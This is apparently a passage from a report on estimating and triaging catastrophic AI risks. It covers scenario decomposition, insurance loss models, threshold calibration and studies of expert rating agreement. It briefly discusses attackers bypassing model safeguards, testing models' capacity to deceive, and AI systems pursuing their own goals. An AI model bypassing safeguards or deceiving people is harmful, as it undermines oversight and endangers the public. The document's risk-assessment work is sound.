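| Criminals attempt the attack | 0.3 a year | 0.3 a year | 0.1 to 1 a year |
| They obtain working attack software | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
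| The attack cuts off power for days | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| The power cut kills 100 to 1,000 people | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| **Frequency of the disaster** | **0.27 in a million a year** | **8.1 in a million a year** | **0.1 to 1,000 in a million a year** |

The model makes the disaster 30 times as frequent. A factor of ten comes from writing the attack software and a factor of three from keeping the power off. The steps also show where to look for evidence. Security researchers can test whether the model writes working attack software, grid engineers can judge how quickly they would restore power, and health records from past power cuts give a rough idea of how many people would die.

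Researchers can run experiments to measure how much AI changes some steps. *Dark Speculation* describes an exercise, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Raman and colleagues recommend such "human uplift" studies for weapons risks and mention comparing either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval with a threshold. If the threshold is a 20-point increase in success and a study finds a 12-point increase with a confidence interval from 1 to 23, the average is below the threshold but the upper end is above it. They advise researchers to repeat such a study with more participants.

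As in a risk graph, the ranges multiply. Each step in the power grid example is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. If the errors are independent and each value is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the disaster's frequency is between about 1.1 and 90 in a million per year.

The steps may well be linked, though. For example, a few successful attacks could encourage more criminals to try. An expert who suspects such links has good reason to keep the full range.

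### Writing disasters and estimating their cost

Breaking a scenario into steps works only if someone has thought of the scenario. *Dark Speculation* proposes a permanent, repeating process for coming up with scenarios and assessing them. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each one is, and decision-makers receive a summary.

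The paper's model for this is a data request from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In 2024, the programme asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium-137 had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The request specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and direction, and the districts the caesium would reach. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

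*Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Each cycle moves some from the first group to the second, where underwriters can work on them. Analysts who use only past events give no weight to the first two groups.

The paper's mathematical model builds on a standard formula from insurance. If N(t) catastrophes happen in a period t and each causes a loss Z, the total loss is:

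X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest version, catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate, and the size of a loss does not depend on how often they happen. The average yearly loss is then the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe. If a type of attack happens on average once in 50 years and causes an average of $500 million in damage, the average yearly loss is $10 million.

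According to the paper, it helps to keep the writers independent of the underwriters, to study several kinds of risk in parallel, and to describe causes and possible countermeasures in detail. Detail can also reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters see everything that would have to go right for an attacker.

The terrorism precedent helps more with severity than with likelihood. Insurers had to estimate losses assuming the bomb had gone off, and the part of the request quoted in the paper does not cover the chance of that happening. They also knew which buildings and workers they insured in the area. For a new AI capability, likelihood may be harder to estimate than severity.

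A detailed story also needs a definition of the events it represents. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, so an underwriter has to decide whether the story represents any such bomb in Atlanta or any in an American city. The estimated frequency could differ greatly between the two. This is the same problem as choosing how finely to divide scenarios, and the writers and underwriters have to solve it before they can compare an estimate with a limit.

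### An illustrative calibration

Raman and colleagues suggest how a regulator might word a numerical threshold, for example as a "z% increase" in the likelihood of losing control of an AI system, without specifying the percentage. As an illustration, suppose a regulator limits the total frequency of AI-enabled events that kill 100 to 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000 a year. This is close to the limit HSE's upper line would give for one chemical site.

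If analysts list 20 scenarios and give each an equal share, the limit for each is:

1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 5 in a million a year

The power grid attack is one of the 20 scenarios. In the table, yellow again marks the band that contains the limit for one scenario. The last column shows the results if the analysts list 200 scenarios, which reduces the limit for each to 0.5 in a million.

| Frequency per year | Colour with 20 scenarios | Colour with 200 scenarios |
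|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Red | Red |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Red | Red |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Yellow | Red |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Green | Yellow |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Green | Green |

Every boundary moves down by one band. The power grid attack, whose best estimate is 8.1 in a million, is yellow with 20 scenarios and red with 200, although the attack itself is the same.

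The analysts do not need to agree on the exact number of scenarios, because any number from 11 to 99 keeps the limit within the same tenfold band and gives the same colours as 20. Reserving half the total for scenarios nobody has thought of doesn't change the colours either, since the limit for each of the 20 scenarios falls from 5 to 2.5 in a million, which is still within that band.

An expert might keep the full range for the power grid attack, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 a year. With 20 scenarios, this range includes green, yellow and red bands. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 100,000, exactly on the boundary between yellow and red, so an assessor forced to choose one colour would be choosing arbitrarily. The assessor should instead record the result as "undetermined, study further".

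This result should be kept separate from yellow, which means that the frequency is within a factor of ten of the limit. The expert's range runs from 50 times below the limit to 200 times above it. If there were 200 scenarios, the range would cover only yellow and red, so the analysts would at least know not to set the hazard aside.

A cautious developer would apply the same safeguards to an undetermined hazard as to a red one until the study is complete. If the expert considers every part of the range equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that the frequency is above 5 in a million, and the average frequency is about 1 in 9,200 a year. That average is more than the limit for all 20 scenarios together because the highest values in the range dominate it.

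Further study should focus on the steps that people can test. Suppose tests of the model and the grid show that the two middle steps each have a probability of 0.01. The range then shrinks to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 a year, and red is no longer possible. If each probability is 0.1 instead, the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, and the hazard is certainly red. Either way, the experts don't have to settle how many criminals will try.

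### How an AI model differs from a chemical plant

The calculation above borrows its logic from process safety, where an engineer can inspect the pipes and tanks and knows which chemicals they contain. Nobody can list all the scenarios for a general-purpose AI model. Raman and colleagues repeat advice from Koessler and colleagues that a limit should be stricter if the analysis covers fewer kinds of harm. For example, a limit for cyberattacks alone must leave room for the risk from biological weapons and from harms that are not yet on any list.

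A single failure of an AI model can also set off many scenarios at once. If the 20 scenarios are independent and each happens 5 times in a million years, two will almost never happen in the same year. But suppose all 20 depend on the same way of bypassing the model's safeguards, and 5 times in a million years criminals discover it and carry out all 20 attacks. The expected number of deaths is unchanged, and every scenario still meets its own limit, but a single disaster now kills 2,000 to 20,000 people.

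That disaster belongs in a more severe band with a stricter limit. If the limit falls tenfold with each severity band, events with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths may together happen up to 10 times in a million years, and events with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths only once. At 5 times in a million years, this disaster would use up half of the first limit but would be five times the second. Analysts should therefore enter a shared weakness, such as a way around the safeguards or the theft of the model, as a separate scenario.

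Unlike a leaking pipe, attackers also adapt to defences. Suppose new safeguards make ten of the 20 attacks impossible. If accidents caused the harm, the total frequency would fall by half. But if the attackers switch to the other ten targets and succeed as often as before, the total stays the same and each remaining attack becomes twice as frequent. An assessor who updates only the ten blocked scenarios will wrongly report that the total has halved.

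The AI system may develop new ways to fail. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling it to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Component failure rates, the basis of the reactor calculation, are of limited use for such a system.

### Giving a calibration an expiry date

AI capabilities can change within months, so a calibration needs an expiry date. In the RAND exercise, a language model gave little benefit in planning a biological attack, but by July 2025 OpenAI was taking the precaution of treating a new model as High in biology. A developer that had used RAND's result in its 2024 risk estimate would have needed to replace that result by then.

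Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major model update, a newly discovered exploit or a scheduled review, and name someone responsible for starting it. A change in an indicator can also trigger one. For example, a developer might regularly test how well its model deceives people and reassess the risks if the score jumps.

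A simple calculation can help to set the date of the scheduled review. If the frequency of a hazard doubles at regular intervals, it reaches its limit after:

time = doubling time × log₂(limit / present frequency)

Suppose a hazard has a frequency of 1 in a million a year, which doubles every four months, and the limit is 5 in a million. The frequency will reach the limit in about nine months, so the calibration should expire before then. If the frequency doubled every year, it would take about 28 months. The doubling time is a guess, because researchers can track how fast capabilities grow but not how fast the frequency of an unprecedented disaster grows. Even so, a workbook assessment with a five-year period could be far out of date before the period ends.

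Some parts of a calibration need updating more often than others. The limit on total deaths is a value judgement and may stay the same for a decade. The list of scenarios grows as people discover new uses for a model, and the probability that an attack succeeds may change with every release. A developer can therefore update the scenarios and probabilities every few months without reopening the political argument about how much risk is tolerable.

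When a developer makes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works) publicly available, the calibration before release has to cover everything people may later do with them, because the developer cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can still withdraw it if a later assessment shows that it is too dangerous. Raman and colleagues point out that cheaper computing makes it easier for others to add capabilities to a model with public weights, and they want enough margin to keep it safe "between calibrations". They suggest setting its threshold well below human expert level, for example halfway there.

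## Whether anchored scales make assessors agree

Even an up-to-date calibration is of little use if two assessors using it put the same hazard in different bands. Anchors are the descriptions attached to the levels of a scale, and a numerical anchor is a range, such as 10 to 100 deaths. Numerical anchors should make ratings more consistent because they give each level the same meaning for everyone. Experiments support this for readers interpreting words such as "likely", but there is much less evidence that anchors make experts rate AI hazards alike.

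### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of hazards that two assessors put in the same band. This share can be high by chance when one band is very common. If two assessors each label 90% of hazards green and the rest red at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore prefer statistics that compare the disagreement between assessors with the differences between hazards or with the disagreement expected by chance.

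The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the hazards:

ICC = variance between hazards / (variance between hazards + variance between assessors + remaining variance)

Suppose one assessor rates four hazards 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the hazards identically, but the second assessor's ratings are always one level higher. The variance is 1.67 between hazards and 0.5 between assessors, with no residual variance, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77. If the ratings were 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, 4, 4, 5, the assessors would still differ by one level, but the ICC would be only 0.33. A low ICC can mean that the assessors' ratings are far apart or that the hazards hardly differ.

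*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) uses a common guideline for the ICC. Values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and higher values excellent.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The ordinal version gives more weight to larger gaps between ratings and leaves out missing ratings. Krippendorff considered 0.667 the lowest value that allows even tentative conclusions.

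### Words, evidence and values

Suppose two experts assess the chance that criminals will use an AI model to shut down several hospitals next year. One writes "unlikely" and the other "possible". Both may believe the chance is 5% and use different words for it. They may instead have different evidence, for example because only one has seen the developer's test results. Or they may have different values and disagree about whether a hospital has been "shut down" if nobody dies but thousands of operations are postponed.

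Numerical anchors directly reduce only disagreement about what the words on a scale mean. If two experts both put the probability of a hazard at 5%, a band labelled "1–10%" will lead them to the same rating. It won't resolve differences that arise because only one of them has seen the test results, or because they disagree about how much a postponed operation matters.

Anchors can reduce measured agreement. Two experts may both write "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other 0.1%. With numerical bands they would choose different ratings, but the organisation would know more about what its experts believe. A designer can also create agreement by making the bands so wide that nearly every hazard falls into the same one.

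Assessors may also be inconsistent with themselves. If someone rates the same hazard differently a month later without learning anything new, neither evidence nor values explain the change.

### Experiments on words, matrices, rules and scores

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they understood from sentences in the panel's reports. Participants understood the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

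The panel defines its terms in a separate table. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term instead, people's interpretations were closer to the definitions. The sentences were otherwise the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the numerical anchor. An AI developer that defines "unlikely" only in an appendix may therefore lose part of the benefit of defining it.

But the participants were interpreting someone else's probability rather than estimating their own. The result suggests that a manager will understand an assessor's "unlikely (1–10%)" better than "unlikely" alone, though it doesn't show that two assessors will choose the same band for a new hazard.

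*How people understand risk matrices, and how matrix design can improve their use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix was not always better than plain text. When the scales rose in unequal steps, people understood the matrix better if its labels rose by multiplication rather than by equal steps. This supports the case for showing users that a band is ten times worse than the one below it.

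When choosing how to deal with a risk, participants preferred reducing its impact to reducing its likelihood. Clearer labels improved their understanding but did not change this preference, as one would expect if anchors affect how people interpret words but not what they value. The experiments measured comprehension, so they don't show whether clearer labels would make assessors agree more.

Evidence from people who rate hazards professionally comes from the car industry. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) of automated automotive systems*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) addressed the ambiguous categories in ISO 26262 by writing explicit rules for turning measurable features of a situation into ratings. They tested the rules for severity and controllability in a workshop with functional-safety experts. They reported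 that the rules reduced variation in ratings, and they revised the rules after the workshop.

The results were qualitative, so they don't give a reliable size for the effect. Rules also leave less to the experts' judgement than numerical anchors do. An anchor might define the highest severity as "more than one death", which leaves each expert to predict how many people a collision would kill. A rule might assign that severity to any collision above a stated speed, so the experts don't have to make that prediction. They will then agree more often, but if the stated speed is wrong, they will all make the same mistake. Khastgir and colleagues warn that the rules must cover a wide range of hazards.

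CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, defines a category for every answer, but its users still disagree. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 users and found that they rated certain factors inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. When 59 users assessed the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% changed their severity ratings.

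The likely causes of a change in one person's rating are ordinary inconsistency and categories that leave room for interpretation, since differences in values between people cannot explain it. The study shows that defined categories are not enough to make users agree. It had no group that used another scale, so it does not show whether users would disagree even more without defined categories.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

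Jafari and colleagues studied agreement among experts who assessed AI directly. They wrote messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot and collected 360 answers from four language models. Three psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

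The likelihood scale defined its levels with numerical ranges, such as 1–20% for "low" and 21–50% for "moderate", while the other scales described theirs in words. Agreement was still poor. Across all the factors, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 and alpha was 0.147.

| Factor | Anchors | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Percentages | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | Words | 0.186 | −0.001 |
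| Active listening | Words | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | Words | 0.087 | −0.203 |

Assessors agreed no more on likelihood, which had a scale with percentages, than on severity. This is not a fair test of numerical anchors, because likelihood and severity are different judgments and nobody rated likelihood without the percentages. Agreement might have been even lower without them. The study shows that anchors and a training session together do not guarantee agreement.

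The low ICCs for harm may exaggerate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. In the published scales, 5 means a harmless answer. One psychiatrist, Rater C, averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and the gaps between psychiatrists on these factors were less than one level. Most answers were therefore rated near the harmless end of the scale, with little variation between answers. As in the example with ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 4, this lowers the ICC even if the assessors are not far apart.

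Jafari and colleagues interpret Rater C's figures as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most potential harm, but by their published scales, Rater C saw the least. Either the scales or the interpretation must be the wrong way round. This matters because they cite these ratings as evidence that Rater C applied a consistently strict philosophy.

The severity and likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists mostly formed one overall impression of how dangerous an answer was and used it for both ratings. If assessors do the same with AI hazards, nearly all the hazards will lie along one diagonal of the matrix, and the second rating will add little information. Matrix users can check for this by calculating the same correlation in their own ratings.

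### How much of the disagreement was about values

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist. One gave priority to avoiding direct harm, another cared most about whether an answer would encourage someone to seek help, and a third stressed cultural context. The researchers conclude that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies and that more training would not resolve it.

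The main example is the factor for boundaries and disclaimers. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A rated 4. In the interviews, Rater C said that a high rating required the chatbot to tell users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A accepted an answer that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Part of this conflict comes from the scale's wording, however. A 4 requires a "clear role statement", but the scale doesn't specify whether a recommendation to see a doctor counts as one. A 2 requires both a missing disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale.

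Many of the ratings would probably have been closer if the scale had required a chatbot to identify itself as an AI to get a 4. The psychiatrists could still disagree about whether chatbots should have to do this, but whoever writes the rule could settle that question once, instead of leaving each assessor to settle it for every answer. Similarly, two assessors triaging AI hazards may disagree about how much a postponed operation matters, but they can still give the same rating if the scale states how to count it.

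Some of the disagreement also came from missing information. The psychiatrists saw a single message and had to guess who had written it. One said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." An assessor of an AI hazard has the same difficulty if a scenario mentions "criminals" without specifying their skills or funding. A more detailed scenario would help, but a numerical scale would not.

The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so nobody can tell how often they would have given a different rating the second time. Three people are also too few to represent psychiatrists in general.

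Averaging makes the result more stable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* assessors is:

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises the reliability from 0.269 to 0.525. Reaching the "excellent" level of 0.75 would take nine. But if Rater A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, the level for a partial disclaimer, even though neither rater believes the answer contains one.

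Jafari and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a sign that a case needs closer review, which suits triage well. In their data, ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 levels for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about attention disorders. The difference is statistically significant but small, so a reviewer could not use disagreement alone to find the most serious cases.

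### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which a much larger panel used anchored scales to compare AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

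The study covered 24 types of risk. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert who was almost sure that a risk would cause moderate harm could put 90 points on that level, while an unsure expert could spread the points across several levels. The points therefore show how certain each expert was, which is lost when an assessor chooses a single cell in a matrix.

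The levels had anchors for ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3: Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4: Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5: Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

Experts could interpret the scale differently despite its numbers. A loss of $50 billion falls between levels 4 and 5. The scale also equates deaths with money at different rates. Level 4 starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death, but level 5 starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. An expert who thinks mainly about money will therefore reach "catastrophic" sooner than one who thinks mainly about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

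The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations and governments take no additional measures. The last column is an approximation based on the published intervals and the number of experts in each field.

| Risk | Average severity | Average chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Approximate standard deviation between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 27 points |
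| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 20 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 29 points |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 20 points |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. It estimated that if organisations and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, five would still be above 10% and all 24 would be at 5% or more.

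The published intervals describe how precisely the study estimates the panel's average, not how far individual experts are from one another. With many experts, the average can be precise even if they disagree strongly. The spread follows roughly from:

standard deviation = width of the interval / 3.92 × √(number of experts)

For dangerous capabilities, this is 9.5 / 3.92 × √120, or about 27 percentage points, assuming all 120 experts in that field answered. If only 95 did, it would be about 24 points.

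A standard deviation larger than the average implies a lopsided distribution, because no expert can give less than 0%. If four out of five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 8% and the rest put it at 75%, the average and standard deviation would be about the same as in the study. The average of 21.5% may therefore be far from almost every expert's estimate.

For triage, this spread might matter less than it seems. Both 8% and 75% are far above any limit a regulator would likely set for an event that kills a million people, so both experts would rate the hazard red. An expert whose estimate is 0.0001% might rate it green, but replacing that figure with 1% would barely change the standard deviation. To find out whether experts agree on the triage decision, one therefore needs to count how many estimates are above the limit.

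### Why the Delphi experts disagreed

The experts' comments contain all three kinds of disagreement. One expert asked whether "harm" meant the total harm from an AI system or the difference from a world without it, which the anchor "1 to 99 deaths" doesn't specify. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance would not cover, the additional deaths from using the formula may be fewer than the total.

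Other disagreements were about facts. On the risk that AI systems pursue their own goals, one expert expected that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own and carry out sustained cyberattacks. Another thought AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who was responsible for addressing each risk. One expert compared AI to a knife and argued that the user is more to blame for a crime than the manufacturer. Others held developers mainly responsible because they decide how a model works. Saeri and colleagues think this disagreement is largely about values, while disagreement about who is vulnerable to each risk is largely factual.

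The questions about vulnerability used five levels described only in words, from "not at all" to "extremely" vulnerable. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of risk and group whose median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". Consensus required, among other things, that at least 90% of ratings be within one level of the median. These results are encouraging for quick triage, which mainly has to identify the extreme cases. They also show that experts can agree on some questions without numerical anchors, at least after seeing each other's answers.

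This study cannot show how much the numerical anchors contributed to agreement, because every expert who rated severity had them. Between rounds, the experts also saw charts of the group's ratings and read others' comments, so any convergence could come from new evidence, a better understanding of the question or a wish to fit in with the group.

One question in the study had no severity scale and asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but 20th by average severity. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, because only specialists rated severity, and experts may be concerned about a risk for reasons other than its severity.

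### High agreement between copies of one model

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, but its three judges were language models, not people. They rated how well developers had built 30 AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, and did not rate hazards. They scored each agent from 0 to 3 on each of 40 features, such as whether it stops after a set number of steps. Fixed rules then converted the scores into an overall level from 0 to 7.

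Alpha among the three judges was 0.854, but the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote 87 of the 90 sets of ratings. The judges were therefore mostly copies that read the same material, and they are likely to share the same errors and the same interpretation of an ambiguous word. For this reason, the difference between their alpha and the psychiatrists' 0.147 should not be credited to the scale. Naik and colleagues treat the result as evidence of consistency and did not compare the ratings with those of people.

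More revealing is what happened when they repeated the assessment with new panels.

| Repeated assessment | Alpha between the panels' ratings | Overall levels that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | 0.887 | 27 of 30 |
| Different evidence for most agents | 0.812 | 11 of 22 |

The judges saw only part of each agent's code and documentation, compiled into one file and typically taken from 11 of more than 130 files. For the second comparison, Naik and colleagues changed how they selected this material. The panels' ratings still agreed well, but their overall levels matched no better than chance.

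The two results are compatible because alpha leaves out missing ratings. A judge was supposed to abstain if it had not seen the relevant code. Alpha therefore excluded any feature that only one panel rated, but that feature could still change the agent's overall level. All 22 missing ratings that made an agent's level uncertain concerned material that existed but was not in the judges' file.

A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of evidence. Naik and colleagues started the evidence for nine agents with files whose names suggested safety controls, then asked new judges to rate each agent on six safety features. Of the 54 ratings, 23 changed, compared with six of 54 when only the panel changed. The scale and its anchors were the same in both cases.

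This suggests that, before comparing ratings, a human team should decide what every assessor will read. It should also count "unable to assess" as an answer. Two experts might agree on all ten hazards they both rated, but each leave five others blank because test results were missing. Their alpha would be perfect, even though up to half the list had no pair of ratings to compare.

Agreement also varied greatly between features. Alpha was only 0.22 for whether an agent reports its failures, even though the judges were copies of one model reading identical text. It was 0.50 for whether other people can run the agent, but 74 of those 80 ratings were the same, so the low value again reflects a lack of variety in the cases more than disagreement between judges.

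### What a direct test would require

None of these three AI studies includes a group that rated the same cases without anchors, so none measures how much numerical anchors help. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning experts to one of four groups.

| | Each expert finds their own evidence | All experts read the same file |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale in words** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
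| **Scale with numerical ranges** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All the groups would rate the same AI hazards. Comparing the rows would show the effect of numerical ranges, and comparing the columns would show the effect of shared evidence. If each expert rated a few hazards twice, the researchers could also measure how consistent each expert is.

After choosing a band, every expert should write down a probability and a number of deaths. Suppose experts in the groups with numerical ranges choose the same band more often, but their estimates are as far apart as those in the other groups. The ranges would then have removed confusion about words without bringing the experts' beliefs closer together.

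A scale might also change what experts believe. Experts who are unsure may choose the middle band because it seems the safest answer, and they would then agree for a reason unrelated to the hazard. To test for this, researchers could take the experts whose scale has numerical ranges and give half of them a version with every band ten times lower. If that half wrote down lower probabilities than the other half for the same hazards, some of the agreement would come from the scale.

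## Whether the ratings are accurate, and when their precision is only apparent

Experts who all put a hazard in the same band may all be wrong. The three experts in the invented panel below have read the same test report on a new AI model and hold the same beliefs about how often criminals will use it to cause three kinds of harm. Because they use words differently, they choose three different ratings for each harm on a scale without numbers, but they agree on every harm when the scale has tenfold bands.

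| Harm | Ratings in words | Band that all three choose | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of one hospital | Unlikely, possible, likely | Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Once in 3 years |
| Shutdown of ten hospitals | Rare, unlikely, possible | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Once in 30 years |
| Regional power cut | Very rare, rare, unlikely | Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | Once in 300 years |

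The ratings in the test report are based on criminals trying each attack once, but the model can make a hundred attempts unattended. Every rating is therefore off by a factor of about 100, even though the raters agreed perfectly on the numbers (Krippendorff's alpha is 1).

The same error affects all three ratings, so the panel still has the harms in the right order, and an organisation that only wants to know which to study first would lose nothing. A shared error does the most damage when someone compares the ratings with a limit. If the organisation accepts each harm at most once in 1,000 years, it will set aside the second and third, although all three happen more often than that.

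### A matrix compared with infection data

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu wanted to compare a risk matrix with real data. They decided against testing one on drinking water, although many waterworks use matrices, because monitoring data reveal little about the risk to health and outbreaks are rare in rich countries. Eight years later, Lane and Hrudey wrote in *A critical review of risk matrices used in water safety planning* (2023) that no study had evaluated whether waterworks' matrices are built to assess risk accurately.

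Vatanpour and colleagues chose 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on. They took the frequency of each from Canadian public-health reports for 1987 to 1996, mostly as the share of blood donors who carried it. They judged severity themselves on five levels, worth from 10 to 100,000 points, and multiplied frequency by severity. Four of the results show how widely the risks differed.

| Infection | Frequency | Severity | Risk |
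|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| TT virus | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| HIV | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Bacterial contamination | 0.000026 | 100 | 0.003 |

Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), and Cox predicted that a matrix could do worse than chance under that condition. Yet among the 12 infections, the matrix never gave a larger risk a milder colour than a smaller one. Its main defect was range compression, since risks from 0.003 to 3 were all green.

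Few infections fell in the middle of the matrix, so the researchers generated four more from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated yellow, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the TT virus was rated green despite its higher risk of 3 (or 10 according to the curve). The predicted misranking therefore appeared only when the generated points were included.

The risks in this study are only partly measured, because the frequencies came from data but the severity points came from judgement. Changing those points can reverse the ranking. With each severity level worth ten times the one below it, the Epstein-Barr virus is 900 times as great a risk as HIV. If each level were worth 100 times the one below it, HIV would score 1,000 and the Epstein-Barr virus 900. The study measures how well a matrix agrees with a calculation, but it can't show whether assessors foresee what will happen,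 because nobody had recorded a forecast in advance.

### How weather forecasters repair and score a matrix

Weather services record forecasts in advance and usually learn the outcome within days. Several, including Britain's Met Office, use a matrix to decide when to warn the public. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a way to make such matrices coherent and to score the forecasts afterwards.

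A forecaster using a matrix with separate severity categories might give moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. If a warning requires at least a 10% chance in any one category, the forecaster issues none, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. An 11% chance of moderate rain with no chance of anything worse does lead to a warning. Dividing the probability among severity categories has the same effect as accident splitting.

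The repair has three steps:

1. Each severity category includes everything worse, so the categories become "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme".
2. The forecaster chooses a probability band for every category instead of ticking one cell in the whole matrix.
3. The service issues the highest warning level among the chosen cells.

The colours must also never become milder as severity or probability rises. In an example for Sydney, the categories begin at 100, 150 and 200 mm of rain in a day, and the probability bands are divided at 10%, 40% and 70%. A forecaster who sees a 66% chance of more than 100 mm chooses "likely" for that category and "possible" for the other two. The warning takes the colour of the highest of the three cells, which is orange.

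The lowest probability band never leads to a warning, much like the green bottom row in Cox's matrices. This is acceptable only if the band ends low enough, and Taggart and Wilke derive the boundary from the costs of the two possible errors:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a flood is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If missing an AI-enabled attack were 999 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the threshold would be 0.1%.

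The score is calculated after the event and treats every boundary between probability bands as a separate yes-or-no forecast. At a boundary of 10%, a false alarm adds 0.1 points and a miss adds 0.9. At 70%, a false alarm adds 0.7 and a miss adds 0.3. Correct forecasts add nothing, so a lower score is better. In the Sydney example, 136 mm of rain fell.

| Category | Forecast | Did it happen? | Penalty |
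|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 mm | Likely (40–70%) | Yes | 0.3 |
| More than 150 mm | Possible (10–40%) | No | 0.1 |
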